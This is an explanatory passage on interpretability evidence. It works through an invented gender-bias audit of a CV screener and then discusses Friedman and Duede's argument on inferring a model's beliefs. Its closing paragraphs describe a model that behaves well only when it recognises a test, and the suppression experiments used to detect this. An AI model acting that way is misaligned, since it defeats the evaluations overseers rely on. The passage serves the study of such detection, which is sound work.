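In this invented audit, an auditor makes 2,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in names and pronouns. She has already chosen the internal feature to test and how to edit it, using a separate set of CVs that distinguished gender from career breaks. The screener recommends interviews for 52% of the men's versions and 40% of the women's. It recommends only the man in 300 pairs and only the woman in 60, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.2 to 13.8 points for the 12-point gap.

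The auditor then sets the feature to its average value for women or for men. Giving the men's CVs the women's value (installation) lowers the men's rate by 9 points, and giving the women's CVs the men's value (removal) raises the women's rate by 3. An edit of the same size in a random direction changes either rate by 1 point.

| Interview rate | Feature at men's value | Feature at women's value |
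|---|---|---|
| Man's name | 52% | 43% |
| Woman's name | 43% | 40% |

The 9 and the 3 are the effects of the same feature with a man's name and with a woman's name. They happen to add up to 12, but they aren't two shares of the gap. The screener seems to have at least one other route from the name to the recommendation. An applicant loses 9 points if either route carries a female signal and 12 if both do. The auditor can therefore say that the feature can produce most of the gap, but not that it is responsible for three-quarters of the gap or that removing it would close the gap.

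The table also shows the predicted effects of two repairs. Giving everyone the men's value would leave a gap of 9 points. Giving everyone the women's value would leave a gap of only 3 points, which would look much better in a fairness report, but the gap would shrink because the model would reject more men.

The evidence that the screener uses the feature on women's CVs is weaker. Removing the feature turned 70 rejections into interviews and 10 interviews into rejections, compared with 30 and 10 for the random edit. Removal therefore raised the interview rate by 2 points more than the random edit did, with an interval of about 0.9 to 3.1 if the two results are independent. But the auditor tested only one random direction. If the auditor tried 100 and several changed the rate by 3 points, as much as removal did, the result would no longer support a special role for this feature.

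For the outcome test, experienced recruiters read 1,000 fresh applications without names and decide who deserves an interview. Fixing the feature at the men's value changes 40 of the screener's recommendations, 22 from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. The net gain is 0.4 percentage points, with an interval of −0.8 to 1.6. Forty flips of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly 64% of the time, so the auditor can't claim either that the edit improves recommendations or that it makes no difference. If 22 to 18 were the true ratio, she would need nearly 20,000 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Even then, "right" would only mean that the recruiters agree, and they may themselves be prejudiced against career breaks.

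Mechanistic Validity recommends reporting the strongest and weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope along with the tier. For this audit, the report might read:

```
Verdict      Causally suggestive, pending more random directions
Strongest    Installing the feature lowers men's interview rate by 9 points
Weakest      Removing it raises women's rate by only 3 points
Main gap     The other route from the name to the recommendation
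Scope        This model version, these jobs, this CV format
Benefit      Not established
```

The company shouldn't adopt the edit as a repair on this evidence. But the behavioural test alone gives it good reason to stop relying on the screener for these jobs, because changing a name moves the interview rate by 12 points.

### Claims about what a model believes or wants

Release decisions can also involve claims about a model's beliefs or aims, such as that it broke a rule by accident. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers can't settle such claims by finding an internal state that fits a definition.

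Friedman and Duede's main example is belief. On one account, an internal state counts as a belief if it is usually accurate, fits with the model's other beliefs, occurs across topics and guides what the model does. Friedman and Duede object that a working assumption, which philosophers call an acceptance, could meet the same conditions. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same when the practical stakes change, whereas acceptances vary with the stakes. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and see how the internal state responds.

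Suppose the screener has a state that seems to represent "people with career breaks do worse work". The company could tell the screener that wrongly rejecting a good applicant is a very serious mistake. If the screener then stopped counting breaks against people, that would suggest the state is a working assumption. If the screener changed only after reading evidence that such people do equally well, the state would look more like a belief. A probe trained on ordinary CVs couldn't separate the two.

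Friedman and Duede also argue that researchers can learn from behaviour what to look for inside a system. Their example, from neuroscience, is fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish's nervous systems using signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that cover only a small part of it. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they had missed in earlier experiments.

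Friedman and Duede want "severe" tests, meaning tests that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. They accept that internal methods may produce important results, but not that these results matter most. They also accept that good behaviour in one context may not carry over to another.

That last concession matters for release decisions and leads to the best case for internal evidence. One model might behave well because it has good aims, and another only when it recognises a test. Both would give the same answers in every test the second model recognises, so none of those tests is severe. Varying the context helps only if some versions are convincing enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests. Friedman and Duede mention behaviour that changes under observation as a further problem for behavioural analysis, but they don't solve it. They also quote the philosophers Simon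 Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, who point out that we have limited behavioural evidence about language models compared with people, but that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs".

Access to a model's internals allows experiments that aren't possible by observing behaviour alone, such as Anthropic's suppression test on Claude Mythos Preview. Access doesn't guarantee understanding, though, because the tools for reading those internals make errors. If suppressing the model's awareness of being tested leads to serious misconduct and a placebo edit doesn't, the earlier good behaviour is much less reassuring. If suppression doesn't change the behaviour, that is weaker evidence of good aims, because the edit may have missed something.

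Friedman and Duede's argument is therefore strong against conclusions drawn only from reading a model's representations, and weaker against conclusions drawn from editing them, because researchers judge an edit by what the model then does. A developer could also combine the two approaches by varying the stakes and the evidence across many scenarios, as Friedman and Duede recommend, and running each scenario with and without the suppression. A model that is honest only when it recognises a test should become less honest under suppression, especially where it gains from lying.
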